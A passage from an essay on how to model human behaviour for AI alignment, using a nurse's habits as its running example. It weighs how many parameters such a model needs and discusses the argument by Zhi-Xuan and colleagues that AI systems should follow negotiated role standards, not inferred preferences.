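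Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a simple model. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the simple model missed, then revised the simple model to account for them. In one task, people chose between products with several expert ratings. A short formula combining two heuristics predicted their choices about as well as Centaur, so at least some of what the large model had learned about that task can be expressed with a few parameters.

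### What a model has to represent

The evidence so far suggests six things that a model of the nurse would need, beyond a fixed reward for each outcome:

- Changing needs. Hunger changed what the Amsterdam employees planned to eat.
- Several horizons. The Berkeley subjects' present bias for money barely predicted their present bias for work. If objectives do have different discount factors, Pitis's result means that a consistent planner must also remember when the plan began.
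- Actions triggered by context. After long practice, people in a hurry pressed a key that they knew was no longer correct, and in the value-free account of habit, repetition alone can produce such a pull.
- Rules that block trade-offs. Many of the men in Odisha refused another caste's work even for the largest bonus.
- Error that depends on difficulty. Bernheim and colleagues' subjects made fewer mistakes once they had written down what each option would pay.
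- Objectives that change. American migrants' taste in brands went on shifting for decades after they moved.

We could keep a single reward function by adding hunger and habit strength to the description of the situation, but we would then have many more rewards to estimate. Ten places with three actions in each need 30 rewards. Adding three levels of hunger and five strengths of habit makes 150 situations and 450 rewards. Most of those situations would occur too rarely for us to estimate their rewards.

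Building in some structure leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. Suppose the nurse has four objectives. A plain model needs five numbers: three relative weights, one discount factor and one error rate. Giving each objective its own discount factor adds three. Letting each weight respond to a need adds four, and habit adds two (how fast it grows and how strongly it affects her choices). A rule, an effect of difficulty on error and a rate of change in the weights add one each, bringing the total to 17. We can record some inputs, such as her location and when she last ate, rather than estimate them.

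Seventeen parameters are too many to estimate from 25 laboratory choices. They may be manageable for a hospital worker who has 75 chances to wash her hands in one shift, but we can't estimate her discount factor for buying a house from those records. We need varied data as well as a lot of it, and for rare decisions we would have to pool many people and assume that they are alike in some respects. Flexible models also fit invented data well, as Fudenberg and colleagues found with prospect theory, so we should add each component only where it improves predictions of choices we didn't use for fitting. For handwashing, habit may be enough. For a choice between jobs, we could probably leave out habit and keep the rules and the changing objectives.

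### Should AI systems follow inferred preferences?

An assistant that watched the nurse's breaks and ordered more crisps would be acting on the preference her behaviour seemed to reveal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not be designed this way. Their objection goes beyond habits and errors. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and that some of those values may have no common scale. A utility function records at most the resulting preferences and omits why the nurse stayed for her colleague. That reason would matter if the colleague turned out to be lying about being ill.

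Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a perfect model of someone's preferences would determine what an AI system should do. A good accountant or doctor follows standards that suit the role rather than trying to satisfy a client's every preference. They propose that AI systems should also follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. An assistant for hospital staff might then have to respect a worker's stated health goals, ask before acting on a pattern it had noticed, and refuse requests that endanger patients.

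The best reply to this argument is that it rules out only a crude use of preferences. Stuart Russell, one of Abdel Sadek's co-authors, has long proposed that machines should treat behaviour as evidence about what people want and remain uncertain about the answer. A machine that allowed for habit would consider both habit and preference as explanations for the nurse's snacking on crisps, and might ask her. Relying on preferences also protects people from paternalism, since a standard that others have agreed on can override what a particular nurse wants for her own life. The negotiators would also have to settle disagreements about the standards, which means finding out what trade-offs each of them would accept.

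I find this reply convincing as a defence of using behaviour as evidence.

It is weaker as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because a machine needs some criterion for mistakes before it can treat the crisps as a possible one. Negotiated standards could be one source of that criterion.
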